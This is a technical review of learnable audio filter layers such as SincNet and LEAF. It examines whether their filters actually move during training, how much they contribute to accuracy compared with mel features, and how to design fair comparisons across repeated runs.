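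The model's 96.3% accuracy depended on training it with a trust-region method. This method uses the curvature of the error to predict the effect of each step, and limits the step to the range where that prediction holds. With ordinary gradient descent, the same model reached 72.3% after 25 steps and 92.1% after 1,000. By then, the gradient was slightly smaller than after 15 trust-region steps, when accuracy was already 95.5%, so a small gradient is not enough to show that a layer has found good parameters. Gradient descent used a single fixed step size, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

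The trained layer applies the same stretch to every signal. Angino and colleagues regard this stretch parameter as interpretable because a tire signal's width depends on the vehicle's speed. The parameter can reflect the typical speed in the recordings, but finding the car's speed during a particular revolution would require fitting the stretch separately to each signal.

Fixed curves would miss the identifying sounds in drone recordings, because these sounds can occur anywhere in a short clip. Ungvári and colleagues instead used a convolutional layer that learns ten scales, one zero and ten poles but no positions, for a total of 31 parameters again. The back end has a hidden layer of 200 units.

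The change also made the scales harder to interpret. In the studio tests, each filter was 32 samples long at 192,000 samples per second. Like WaveletKernelNet's filters for bearings, it was too short to hold a full cycle of any frequency below 6,000 Hz. One drone's two-blade rotors, at 5,000 to 7,800 revolutions per minute, produce a basic tone of about 170 to 260 Hz. The filters could not isolate this tone, though the network may have used higher overtones or other high-frequency noise.

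## Training the layer and checking that it learned

A filter's cutoffs and a wavelet's scale are readable before training begins, so readable values afterwards do not prove that the layer learned anything. Checking that requires comparing the trained values with the initial ones. Several groups have done this for LEAF, the Gabor-filter layer from Google Research, and most found that its filters had hardly changed.

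### Setting up the training

The designer first picks initial values. *Speaker Recognition from raw waveform with SincNet* suggests either drawing the cutoffs at random between 0 Hz and half the sampling rate or copying them from the mel filterbank. Ravanelli and Bengio copied them, because the mel scale puts more filters at low frequencies, which carry much of the information about a speaker's identity. *ISAC* (2025), which presents a filterbank modelled on human hearing, cites evidence that learnable filters benefit from this kind of initialization.

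Curve-fitting layers have no standard scale. Kovács and colleagues tried a grid search over possible values, and also tried pretraining the layer to rebuild its input signals before classification. They found pretraining especially useful for complex waveforms, which may need more parameters. It helps to save the layer's values before and after pretraining, to tell which changes came from the signals and which came later from the labels.

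Each parameter also needs a valid range. LEAF keeps its centre frequencies between 0 and half the sampling rate. The sinc layer in Asteroid, an open-source audio toolkit, has default minimums of 50 Hz for the lower cutoff and 50 Hz for the width of the band. If a trained filter's lower cutoff is exactly 50 Hz, the limit may have kept it from going lower. If the program clips a value only when computing the filter and stores it unclipped, the stored value can drift out of range. Small changes to it then no longer affect the filter, so its gradient is zero and training cannot bring it back. Clipping the stored value after every training step avoids this.

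The layer and the back end then train together to reduce the same classification error. The gradient for the layer passes back through the whole back end and can shrink on the way, a problem known as vanishing gradients. Ravanelli and Bengio consider the first layer of a deep network especially prone to it. Ámon and colleagues give it as one reason for the reconstruction penalty in their wavelet layer. The penalty depends directly on the curves, so its gradient does not pass through the back end.

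The unit in which a program stores a parameter can also limit how far the parameter moves in training. Zeghidour and colleagues trained LEAF with a learning rate of 0.0001 using Adam, a common algorithm that rescales its corrections so that each step changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate. At 16,000 samples per second, a centre frequency stored as a fraction of the sampling rate can move 1.6 Hz per step and could cross its whole range in 5,000 steps. A duration σ stored in samples can move only 0.0001 samples per step, so doubling it from 100 to 200 samples would take a million steps in the same direction, which is as long as LEAF's entire training. If the program stored the logarithm of σ instead, doubling would take about 7,000 steps. Units could therefore explain why bandwidths stay put, but not why centre frequencies do.

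### Four starting points for one layer

Filters that start on the mel scale and end there may have done so because of where they started, so the result doesn't show that the mel scale is the right choice. *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn* (Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte, 2023) tested the effect of the starting point by training the same layer from four different ones. If the task determines where the filters end up, the starting point should not matter much.

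The researchers used 40 Gabor filters in a faster version of LEAF, with the original energy normalisation (PCEN). One bank started on the mel scale and another on the Bark scale, both of which come from research on hearing. A linear bank started with equally spaced filters of equal width. A random bank was meant to be a poor starting point. The researchers drew its centre frequencies at random, sorted them and made each filter wide enough to reach its neighbours.

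One task was to detect speech in recordings with added background noise, and the other was to identify 397 bird species from their calls. Most of the energy in speech lies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, while birds call between about 800 and 8,000 Hz, so the researchers expected the two tasks to shape the filters differently. For each initialization of the filters, they also trained a version with them frozen, in which PCEN and the back end could still learn.

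To measure movement, they treated each filter's frequency response as a probability distribution, with P for the response before training and Q for the response after it. The Jensen-Shannon distance compares both with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

D(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), with KL(A‖B) = Σ A(x) log₂(A(x)/B(x))

The distance is 0 if the response has not changed and 1 if the old and new bands do not overlap. For example, a filter might first cover two frequencies equally, (½, ½, 0), and then move up one place to (0, ½, ½). The average is (¼, ½, ¼), each KL term is ½, and the distance is √½, or about 0.71.

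The table gives the average distance over the 40 filters. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cases found with the share of detections that were correct.

| Start | Speech: distance | Speech: F1, frozen | Speech: F1, trained | Birds: distance | Birds: F1, frozen | Birds: F1, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.841 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 0.663 | 0.674 |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
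| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 0.660 | 0.668 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 0.653 | 0.662 |

Training the filters raised F1 in all eight cases. Starting from linear filters gave the best result on both tasks, although earlier work had described them as a poor choice for both. Ordinary log-mel features scored 0.847 on speech and 0.646 on birds.

On speech, the linear and mel banks both stayed close to where they began, although they are very different. With 40 filters up to 8,000 Hz, a linear bank has about five filters below 1,000 Hz and a mel bank has about 14. They can't both be the best arrangement, so Anderson and colleagues suspect that training stops at a local optimum near the start, a set of values that no small change improves. If the optimisation worked as intended, they argue, all four banks would end up with similar scores.

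The random bank is the best evidence for this view. After training, it scored 0.807 on speech, well below the 0.841 of a linear bank whose filters had never been trained, so training did not find the better filters that existed. The other three starts are weaker evidence, because their trained scores on speech differ by only 0.004. Perhaps the back end works about equally well with any of those banks, in which case training would put little pressure on the filters to change. The random start was also a single draw, and the published scores do not include a spread over repeated training runs.

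The bird filters moved further, and the random bank drifted towards even spacing. The other banks kept their overall arrangement even on this task.

### Why movement is hard to measure

If a bell-shaped band keeps its width and only its centre moves, a distance of 0.07 corresponds to a shift of about a sixth of the band's standard deviation, and a distance of 0.51 to about 1.3 standard deviations. The same shift in hertz can therefore give very different distances, depending on how wide the band is.

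A simpler measure of overlap makes this easy to calculate. At each frequency, multiply the two distributions and take the square root, then add up the results. The total is 1 for identical bands and 0 for bands that do not overlap. For two bell curves of equal width it is

overlap = exp(−Δ² / 8σ²)

Here Δ is the shift and σ is the standard deviation of the band, both in hertz. For a shift of 50 Hz, the overlap is 0.88 and the Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.40 if σ is 50 Hz. If σ is 500 Hz, the overlap is 0.999 and the distance is about 0.04.

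This affects the comparison between mel and linear banks. In a mel bank of 40 filters, the bands range from roughly 45 Hz wide at the bottom to 500 Hz at the top, so a small shift of the lowest filters can dominate the average. Anderson and colleagues observed this on speech, where the mel bank's low filters shifted slightly lower in frequency and produced large distances. A linear bank's bands are all about 200 Hz wide. The average distances of 0.13 for mel and 0.07 for linear therefore do not show that the mel filters moved nearly twice as far in hertz.

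A builder should report both the shift in hertz and the shift relative to the band's width. Someone reading the parameters sees the shift in hertz, but only the change in the band's output affects the back end. Moving a wide filter by 50 Hz changes its label but has little effect on its output.

Filter movement can also be meaningless. Two filters that swap places produce large distances but leave the filter bank unchanged, so it helps to sort the filters by centre frequency before comparing them. Random variation in training can move filters too. If several runs from the same start move a filter in different directions, the movement probably has little to do with the data. Another useful check is to test the layer on artificial signals with known frequencies, as Khan and Yener did for their wavelet layer. If the layer cannot find a known frequency in clean signals, it is unlikely to find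 an unknown one in recordings.

### Which parts of LEAF learn

LEAF also learns how much to smooth each band and how to normalise its energy. Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah (2024), in *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?*, compared all these parts before and after training on three speech tasks. The centre frequencies, bandwidths and smoothing filters did not change appreciably. Only the energy normalisation (PCEN) did, and its gain curves differed clearly from the initial ones on all three tasks.

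They also trained versions with some parts frozen. The table gives the average accuracy and spread over three runs. "Filters" here includes the smoothing.

| Parts of LEAF trained | Keywords | Emotions | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78 ± 0.1% | 44.01 ± 8.6% | 91.73 ± 0.4% |
| PCEN only | 95.07 ± 0.2% | 39.66 ± 1.5% | 89.95 ± 2.1% |
| Filters only | 94.62 ± 0.1% | 40.11 ± 1.3% | 95.13 ± 1.4% |
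| All | 95.18 ± 0.3% | 41.10 ± 1.4% | 91.03 ± 0.6% |

On keywords and emotions, training the layer made little reliable difference. On languages, training the filters alone produced the largest gain in the table, 3.4 points, but the gain disappeared when PCEN was trained too. The filters may have moved more when trained alone, which the before-and-after plots wouldn't show because they cover the fully trained version. The gain could also be luck, since there were only three runs.

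Meng and colleagues suggest that the filters stayed put because the initial ones may already be optimal. Anderson and colleagues concluded the opposite from similar observations. But Meng and colleagues started every run from the mel scale, so their experiment cannot show whether the starting filters were good or the training method got stuck. The four-start experiment can, at least in part, and it favours the second explanation. Older evidence also counts against mel being optimal. In *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (2018), filters without a fixed formula settled on a scale that emphasises low frequencies more than mel does.

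Zeghidour and colleagues saw somewhat more change when they trained LEAF on AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds. The filters stayed close to the mel filterbank, though the lowest was centred at about 60 Hz rather than 100 Hz. All the smoothing filters moved towards wider bandwidths, unlike those in the 2024 study. The two studies used different data, so a part that stayed still on one task may change on another.

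The changes in PCEN can be useful. Meng and colleagues trained a network to recognise emotions in clean speech, then retrained only its PCEN on 546 noisy recordings. This recovered some of the accuracy lost in noise. With 40 bands, the retraining adjusted only 160 parameters.

But training can change a parameter without improving the result. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing*, Meng, Sethu and colleagues (2025) froze the filters and smoothing. Accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 41.34% with PCEN left at its initial values to 35.49% when they trained its four parameters per band.

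They then reduced PCEN to two parameters per band and had a small neural network, the controller, set them for every frame of sound, based on the current energy in each band and the layer's previous output. The speaker identification score rose to 49.84%. The score for recognising everyday sounds under noise and changing loudness rose from 40.00% with a fixed layer to 55.75% with the controller. The controller helped less with music. On clean recordings it scored 48.63%, below the 50.63% for two ordinary learned parameters.

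*Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* describes a related design in which the centre frequencies stay fixed and a controller adjusts the sharpness of each filter from frame to frame. Both designs avoid the problem of filters that do not learn, but they are somewhat less readable. A user can still plot the settings at any moment, but in the 2025 version of PCEN a controller with about 4,300 parameters chooses them.

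### Filters that do move

In *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, Yadav and Zeghidour (2022) trained LEAF and SincNet on AudioSet without labels, by having the network recognise which short clips came from the same recording. They then froze all the trained weights and trained a simple classifier on top to recognise 35 spoken commands. They compared mel initialisation with two kinds of random initialisation.

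With LEAF, the random starts reached 76.1% and 75.8%, and the mel start reached 75.0%. With SincNet, the random starts reached 64.5% and 64.2%, and the mel start reached 61.6%. These gaps are mostly no larger than the variation between runs, which was as high as 3.6 points, so the results show only that a random start did no harm. When the researchers trained the same layers with labels, the mel start was ahead again. LEAF scored 0.380 from the mel start and 0.365 and 0.368 from random starts, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

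LEAF's filters also moved much further from their starting points when trained without labels than with them. This is good evidence that their limited movement when trained with labels comes partly from the training task and is not inherent to Gabor filters. From random starts, they settled on an almost evenly spaced frequency scale rather than the mel scale. SincNet's randomly started filters stayed close to their initial frequencies even without labels, so changing the task is not enough to make the filters move far in every layer.

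PCEN again mattered most. With mel initialization and PCEN frozen, LEAF scored 57.4% on the spoken commands, below the 61.2% of an ordinary mel filterbank. Training PCEN added 17.6 points.

In *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition*, Coppieters de Gibson and Garner (2022) trained SincNet with labels to recognise individual speech sounds, and its filters moved. Some became much wider. Of 128 filters that started as narrow mel bands, the researchers counted only 39 as narrow afterwards. The narrow filters that started on other hearing-based scales all ended closer to mel than to their starting scale, although those that started on the ERB scale ended about as close to the Bark scale as to mel. This supports the mel scale, but the researchers decided only after training which filters counted as narrow, and they left the others out of the comparison.

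The researchers suspect that the wide filters compensate for SincNet's max-pooling, which discards information that later layers would need to combine narrow bands into wide ones. When they replaced or postponed the pooling after the first layer, the error rate fell, though some wide filters still appeared. A filter that moves during training may therefore reflect the design of the rest of the network as much as the sound.

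Training can also affect centre frequencies and bandwidths differently within one layer. In *Learnable Frequency Filters for Speech Feature Extraction in Speaker Verification* (2022), the trained bands were narrower than mel bands throughout, but their centres stayed very close to the mel scale. A single average distance would hide this difference, so it is better to report the two separately.

### Remedies

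One possible remedy is to give the layer a higher learning rate than the back end. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022) tried this in *EfficientLEAF* after seeing that their filters barely moved. Some parameters then converged, but classification got worse, and they concluded that the problem needs a better solution. Classification may have got worse because the back end had to keep relearning its task as the features changed. Raising the rate early in training and lowering it later might help, as might changing the units of parameters that move too slowly.

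Training from several initial values takes more compute but is more informative. A builder can include mel, linear and random starts and choose among them by accuracy on validation data. Filters that end in the same places from different starts are much more likely to reflect the task. If they end in different places with equal accuracy, the back end probably doesn't depend on their exact positions. If accuracy also differs, as it did for the random bank in speech detection, training is getting stuck at a worse solution from some starts.

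Regularisation addresses a different problem by discouraging a network from memorising its training examples. Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025) studied an unconstrained convolutional layer trained on 311 hours of telephone speech in *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*. The layer fitted the training data too closely and made errors on 13.2% of words in new recordings, compared with 12.8% for mel features.

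Part of the trouble was masking, a common technique that hides random blocks of the features during training. When the program masks the layer's output, the filters get no gradient from the hidden parts. Vieting and colleagues instead masked the sound's spectrum before it reached the layer. They also randomly sped up or slowed down the recordings without changing their pitch. The two changes together reduced the error rate to 12.5%, close to the 12.4% that mel features reached with the speed changes.

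Fixed-form layers have far fewer parameters, so they are probably less prone to memorising, but masking their output cuts off gradients in the same way. Yadav and Zeghidour masked features only when training with labels, which may have contributed a little to the difference in how far the filters moved.

Freezing the layer is the simplest option and often a sensible one. If a frozen layer is as accurate as a trained one over several runs, training the filters has added computation without any benefit. The builder can then truthfully describe the layer as a fixed filterbank, which is just as readable. Training PCEN may still be worthwhile, if the builder checks that it improves accuracy.

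### What unmoved parameters describe

If a filter's centre frequency is 450 Hz before training and 452 Hz after, the final value still correctly describes what the filter passes, but it mainly reflects the designer's choice of starting point. It is not evidence that 452 Hz matters for detecting drones, because a filter that started at 700 Hz might have ended at 702 Hz. This is true whether training failed to find a better frequency or the centre frequency made no difference to the back end.

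The same caution applies to the wavelet that Ámon and colleagues matched to the P wave of a heartbeat. They do not report where the ten wavelets started or how far they moved. With ten wavelets spread over a single heartbeat, one could easily have started near the P wave. Repeating the training with no wavelet starting there would test their interpretation. If one moved to the P wave in most runs, that would be good evidence that its position was learned from the data.

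## Comparing accuracy with fixed features and unconstrained layers

A layer that restricts its filters to a formula can be more accurate than an ordinary convolution even if the filters barely change in training, because the formula rules out most bad filters from the start. An accuracy gain can therefore come from the restriction, from learning the values in the formula, or from both. Many published comparisons change both at once, and some also change the rest of the network.

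### One back end behind four feature layers

A fair test trains the same back end behind four versions of the feature layer.

| Version | Formula restricts the filters | Training adjusts the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fixed-form layer | yes | yes |
| Frozen fixed-form layer | yes | no |
| Mel filterbank | yes | no |
| Unconstrained convolution | no | yes |

Training adjusts both the learned fixed-form layer and the unconstrained convolution, so the difference in their accuracy measures the benefit of the constraint. Comparing the learned and frozen versions of the fixed-form layer measures the benefit of learning. The mel filterbank is the baseline for judging whether either benefit is worthwhile, because most builders would otherwise use it.

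The pooling and compression after the filters also have to match, and each version needs the same amount of tuning. Otherwise the comparison is between a new layer that its inventors have refined for months and a baseline that they ran once. Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Results on one dataset may not carry over to another, so it is better to test on several. Few studies meet all these conditions.

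### Sinc filters and the amount of data

Ravanelli and Bengio tested SincNet on identifying speakers, with only 12 to 15 seconds of training speech per person. The unconstrained network differed from SincNet only in its first layer. The networks that used mel features had their own designs. One took the mel filterbank's output, and the other took mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which compress that output further. The table gives the share of test sentences that each network assigned to the wrong person.

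| First stage | TIMIT, 462 speakers | LibriSpeech, 2,484 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| SincNet | 0.85% | 0.96% |
| Unconstrained convolution | 1.65% | 1.00% |
| Mel filterbank | 0.86% | 1.55% |
| MFCCs | 0.99% | 2.02% |

On TIMIT, SincNet had about half the error rate of the unconstrained network but only matched the mel filterbank. On LibriSpeech, the constraint made little difference, and both networks that learned from raw sound beat the mel filterbank. Ravanelli and Bengio attribute this difference to the amount of training speech. TIMIT provided less than two hours in total, which they think was too little to find filters much better than the mel ones, while LibriSpeech provided eight to ten. If they are right, the constraint helps most when data are scarce, and learning from raw sound becomes more useful as data increase.

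The explanation is plausible, but these results support it only weakly. TIMIT had three test sentences per speaker, or 1,386 in all, so SincNet and the mel filterbank each made about 12 mistakes and the unconstrained network about 23. The paper gives one figure per system on this task and doesn't show how much results varied over repeated runs. The two collections also differ in more than size. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, and the researchers picked training and test material from it at random, so both could come from the same recording session. A network that works on raw sound may therefore have learned to recognise the microphone as well as the voice.

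The paper's speech recognition results are stronger evidence, because each is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.2 points. On TIMIT, the error rate was 17.2% for SincNet, 18.1% for the unconstrained network and 18.3% for the mel filterbank. On DIRHA, a set of recordings made at a distance in a home, the rates in the same order were 37.2%, 40.0% and 40.1%. The unconstrained network also learned its filters but barely improved on the mel filterbank, so SincNet's improvement seems to depend on the constraint. Nobody ran a version with frozen sinc filters, so it is unclear whether learning the cutoffs contributed.

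### Filters and compression in LEAF

Zeghidour and colleagues compared LEAF with three alternatives on eight tasks, using the same back end of about 4 million parameters. With a separate network for each task, average accuracy was 76.9% for LEAF, 73.9% for a mel filterbank, 73.1% for SincNet and 72.9% for an unconstrained layer. They then trained a single network on eight tasks at once, replacing one speaker dataset with another. LEAF averaged 79.3% and the mel filterbank 77.8%.

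LEAF's lead in the shared network comes entirely from two tasks. Accuracy rose from 24.1% to 31.9% on emotion recognition and from 64.9% to 69.6% on language recognition. On the other six tasks, the gains and losses cancel out. When the researchers resampled the eight tasks to see how much the lead depended on which tasks were included, the p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

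A second experiment separated the effect of the filters from that of the compression. It combined both the mel filterbank and LEAF's filters with each of three compression methods: a plain logarithm, the energy normalisation PCEN, and a version of PCEN that also learns how quickly its running average follows the sound. The table shows average accuracy over the eight separate tasks.

| Compression | Mel filters | LEAF's learned filters |
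|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| PCEN | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| PCEN with a learned running average | 76.0% | 76.9% |

Most of LEAF's three-point lead over the standard mel filterbank comes from PCEN, which raises the mel filterbank's score by 2.5 points. Learning the filters adds between 0 and 0.9 points, depending on the compression. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.7 to 0.8 points, so the evidence that learning the filters helps is weak. A builder who already uses mel features could get most of the improvement by switching the compression to PCEN.

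The difference was even smaller on AudioSet. Performance was measured by d′, which is higher when a system is better at ranking clips that contain a sound above clips that do not. With the 4-million-parameter back end, LEAF scored 2.63, the mel filterbank 2.61 and the unconstrained layer 2.57. With an 81-million-parameter back end, they scored 2.74, 2.71 and 2.70 respectively. The larger back end ranked a clip with the sound above one without it 97.4% of the time with LEAF and 97.2% with mel features.

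SincNet was clearly the most accurate on one task, identifying speakers in interview recordings. It scored 43.5%, compared with 33.1% for LEAF, 31.9% for the mel filterbank and 25.3% for the unconstrained layer. LEAF's filters are just as constrained as SincNet's, so the constraint alone cannot explain SincNet's ten-point lead over LEAF. The two systems also differ in pooling and normalisation, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these from those of the filters.

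### A better-trained mel filterbank

Schlüter and Gutenbrunner repeated the comparison on six tasks with nearly the same back end. EfficientLEAF, their faster version of LEAF, shortens the filters for wide bands and computes low-frequency outputs at fewer positions. It also replaces PCEN, which must process a sound in order, with operations that a graphics processor can run in parallel, such as a learned logarithm and the subtraction of each band's median. The table gives average accuracy and spread over three runs, and the number of one-second examples each front end can process per second in training.

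| Task | LEAF | EfficientLEAF | Fixed mel filterbank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 95.1 ± 0.3% | 95.2 ± 0.1% | 95.1 ± 0.2% |
| Languages | 91.5 ± 0.4% | 86.6 ± 1.0% | 85.6 ± 0.6% |
| Emotions | 50.2 ± 2.3% | 60.2 ± 0.8% | 58.8 ± 3.2% |
| Musical instruments | 69.2 ± 0.2% | 71.7 ± 0.6% | 72.1 ± 0.7% |
| Musical pitches | 92.2 ± 0.1% | 92.4 ± 0.1% | 91.9 ± 0.3% |
| Bird species | 42.3 ± 0.7% | 42.9 ± 0.1% | 39.9 ± 1.9% |
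| Examples per second | 250 | 9,251 | 85,367 |

LEAF beat the mel filterbank on the language and bird tasks, lost on the emotion and instrument tasks, and was about level on the other two. Its lead on languages is doubtful, because the mel filterbank scored higher on the validation recordings, with 79.8% to LEAF's 74.2%. LEAF's lead in the shared network of 2021 came from the emotion and language tasks, so that lead looks fragile.

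Compression again mattered more than the filters. When Schlüter and Gutenbrunner replaced PCEN but kept the learned filters, accuracy on emotions rose from 50.0% to 58.0%, and accuracy on languages fell from 91.4% to 86.5%. EfficientLEAF and the mel filterbank use the same kind of compression, and they differ by at most 3 points on any of the six tasks, with EfficientLEAF ahead on five. Learned filters may help slightly, but most of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs.

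Changes to the training schedule and the mel filterbank's compression narrowed the gap between LEAF and mel features. The original recipe kept the learning rate at 0.0001 for a million batches of 256 excerpts, which would mean nearly 50,000 passes through the 5,144 training recordings in the emotion task. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner started at 0.001, divided the rate by ten whenever ten passes brought no improvement on the validation data, and stopped once it fell below 0.00001. This schedule improved the results of every front end. They also replaced the mel filterbank's plain logarithm with a version of EfficientLEAF's compression in which the logarithm is fixed. On spoken commands, the mel filterbank had scored 92.4% in the LEAF paper, a point behind LEAF. In Schlüter and Gutenbrunner's experiments, both scored 95.1%, although the two papers may have split the data differently.

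Excerpt length affected accuracy much more than the choice of front end did. Training and testing on eight seconds of birdsong instead of one raised LEAF's accuracy from 42.3% to 71.9%. A one-second excerpt of a long recording may not contain the bird.

*Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* also tests LEAF on the spoken commands, alongside the adaptive front end described earlier. LEAF reached only 89.9%, with the same back end and the same numbers of training and test recordings as in Schlüter and Gutenbrunner's study. The adaptive layer scored 90.8%, and its best variant 92.1%. Both beat LEAF as trained in this paper, but neither matched the well-trained mel filterbank's 95.1%. Beating a learnable rival is therefore weak evidence for a new layer's accuracy unless the comparison includes a carefully trained mel filterbank.

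The difference in speed is clearer. The fixed mel filterbank processed about 340 times as many examples per second as LEAF and nine times as many as EfficientLEAF. A program can also compute mel features once and store them, while a learned layer must recompute its output at every training step. *MelT* (2026), which presents a faster way to calculate mel features, similarly reports that LEAF requires roughly 300 times as much computation as the fixed version, which production systems still use. These figures cover only the front end, so a large back end would shrink the difference in total training time.

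### Bathrooms the network has not heard

Chowdhury and colleagues tested SincDPNet on sounds from a bathroom that was not in its training data. They recorded seven classes of sound in five bathrooms and cut the recordings into 21,387 overlapping clips. They used three bathrooms for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. With a random split, training and test clips could have shared echoes, plumbing and even some of the same audio. Networks score close to 100% on this collection when it is split at random, but the existing networks reached only 69% to 77% in the unfamiliar bathroom.

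The results below are averages over three runs. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the seven classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Network | First stage | Parameters | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SincDPNet, most accurate | sinc | 14,040 | 80.2 ± 3.2% | 0.760 ± 0.019 |
| SincNet | sinc | 132,327 | 76.7 ± 1.8% | 0.712 ± 0.013 |
| DS-CNN | MFCCs | 18,311 | 75.3 ± 6.8% | 0.705 ± 0.063 |
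| TinyCNN | MFCCs | 93,575 | 76.5 ± 7.4% | 0.698 ± 0.070 |
| CRNN | MFCCs | 236,967 | 74.6 ± 4.3% | 0.695 ± 0.027 |
| SincDPNet, balanced | sinc | 3,408 | 75.6 ± 1.8% | 0.673 ± 0.029 |
| SincDPNet, smallest | sinc | 2,848 | 75.7 ± 3.8% | 0.661 ± 0.049 |
| ACDNet | unconstrained | 22,055 | 71.7 ± 3.0% | 0.639 ± 0.033 |
| DPNet | unconstrained | 4,944 | 69.3 ± 2.0% | 0.612 ± 0.009 |

The two networks with unconstrained filters are the least accurate, and the two most accurate networks have sinc filters. This suggests the constraint helps, but the networks also have different back ends. The smallest SincDPNet and DPNet are the most closely matched pair, with similar but not identical back ends. The researchers also chose their three versions of SincDPNet after evaluating 24 configurations, and they describe no such search for the other networks. Part of the best model's lead may therefore come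 from tuning.

The smallest SincDPNet has fewer parameters than DPNet but runs more slowly. On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a cheap single-board computer, it took 436 milliseconds to classify a clip, while DPNet took 15. Both are fast enough for clips that last a second and a half, but the difference would matter on a battery-powered device.

### What three runs can show

Chowdhury and colleagues also came close to the fair test, by changing only the first stage of one small SincDPNet.

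| First stage | Macro-F1 over three runs |
|---|---|
| Learned sinc filters | 0.651 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen sinc filters | 0.644 ± 0.046 |
| MFCCs | 0.636 ± 0.044 |
| Unconstrained convolution | 0.615 ± 0.051 |

Taken at face value, the paper's table shows that the constraint adds 0.036 to accuracy and learning the cutoffs adds 0.007. The figures in the paper's discussion are instead 0.014 for the constraint and 0.027 for learning the cutoffs, which the table does not support.

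The variation between runs is larger than any of these gaps. For two versions with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over n runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

SE = √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

For the learned and unconstrained filters, the standard error of the difference is √((0.049² + 0.051²) / 3), or about 0.041. With three runs on each side, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either way. The interval for the benefit of the constraint is therefore −0.08 to 0.15, and the same calculation gives −0.10 to 0.11 for the benefit of learning. Both intervals are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or moderate harm. Three runs could easily miss a difference that matters, so the experiment does not show that the four first stages are equally good.

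The paper also happens to show how much scores can vary by chance. The reference network and one network in a test of filter length appear to be identical, each with 25 filters of 401 coefficients, but one scored 0.651 and the other 0.657. That difference is almost as large as the one between learned and frozen filters.

More runs would help detect the larger gap. If the true benefit of the constraint is 0.036 and the standard deviation is 0.05, about 30 runs of each version would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a benefit of 0.007 would take about 800 runs of each, and few builders would care about a difference that small. Pairing runs of different versions that use the same seed could reduce the number of runs needed, if runs with the same seed tend to do well or badly together.

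Extra seeds cannot make up for testing in only one bathroom, because the spread over seeds measures how much training varies, while a user needs to know how much accuracy varies between bathrooms. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a test that holds out each of the five bathrooms in turn, but they do not report its results.

### Learning with more data

Speech recognition is a cleaner test of learning because the datasets are much larger. In *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers on 960 hours of audiobooks and varied only the first layer. One version used an ordinary spectrogram. The others used 80 filters of 256 coefficients each. These filters were either fixed as a gammatone filterbank (another design based on the ear), initialised as one and then trained freely, or initialised at random.

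All four versions got 5.9% of words wrong on the harder test set, and between 2.9% and 3.0% on the easier one. Training from a random start therefore found filters as good as the hand-designed ones, but no better. The unconstrained layer had 20,480 free coefficients, but this did not reduce its accuracy here as it seemed to on TIMIT. This fits the idea that the constraint matters less when data are plentiful. The results also suggest that learning the filters helps little in speech recognition, where the standard features are already good.

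Standard log-mel features still did slightly better in the same study, with error rates of 5.6% and 2.7%, and the best learnable front end took 57% longer to train. This comparison is less exact because the log-mel system had somewhat different layers between the features and the rest of the network. In the earlier study of telephone speech by Vieting and colleagues, better regularisation nearly closed a similar gap.

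Learning gave much larger gains when the filters could change from moment to moment. When the adaptive layer in *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* ran without the controller that adjusts its filters, accuracy fell on all six datasets. It dropped from 64.8% to 49.8% on everyday sounds and from 90.8% to 87.2% on spoken commands. The centre frequencies were fixed in both versions, so the gain came from adjusting to each sound rather than from finding better permanent values. The paper reports averages of three runs without their spread, but a 15-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

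A large improvement over an earlier system is much weaker evidence for learned filters when the back end changes too. In *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks*, Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik (2025) used a network based on EfficientLEAF to identify ship types from underwater recordings. On recordings from mixed distances, it reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for an earlier system with fixed filters. They credit the trainable filters with most of the improvement. But the earlier system was a different network, and they did not test their own network with a fixed mel filterbank. When they trained on one range of distances at a time, the new network was 1.2 points ahead at the shortest range, 1.2 points behind at the middle range and level at the longest. If learned filters were generally better for ships, they should have helped in these single-range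 tests too.

Either using a different pooling method or adding measurements of the water, such as temperature and salinity, raised accuracy on the mixed distances to more than 96%. Changes after the filters can add almost five points, so a different back end could also explain much of the lead over the earlier system.

### Large pretrained audio models

A builder can also start from a large network already trained on a huge number of recordings. The most direct comparisons with fixed-form layers come from research on detecting faked speech, because AASIST, a widely used detector, normally begins with a sinc layer. Researchers have replaced that layer with wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that learns from recordings without labels. According to *Spoofing attack augmentation* (2023), the version in one such detector was trained on 437,000 hours of speech in 128 languages.

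The results strongly favour the pretrained model. They are measured by equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (2022) reports that the change reduced AASIST's rate from 11.47% to 6.15% on recordings with varied compression and transmission. *Representation Selective Self-distillation and wav2vec 2.0 Feature Exploration for Spoof-aware Speaker Verification* (2022) reports that a related model improved results by 43% with the same back end. With that pretrained model, even a simple three-layer back end outperformed the original AASIST.

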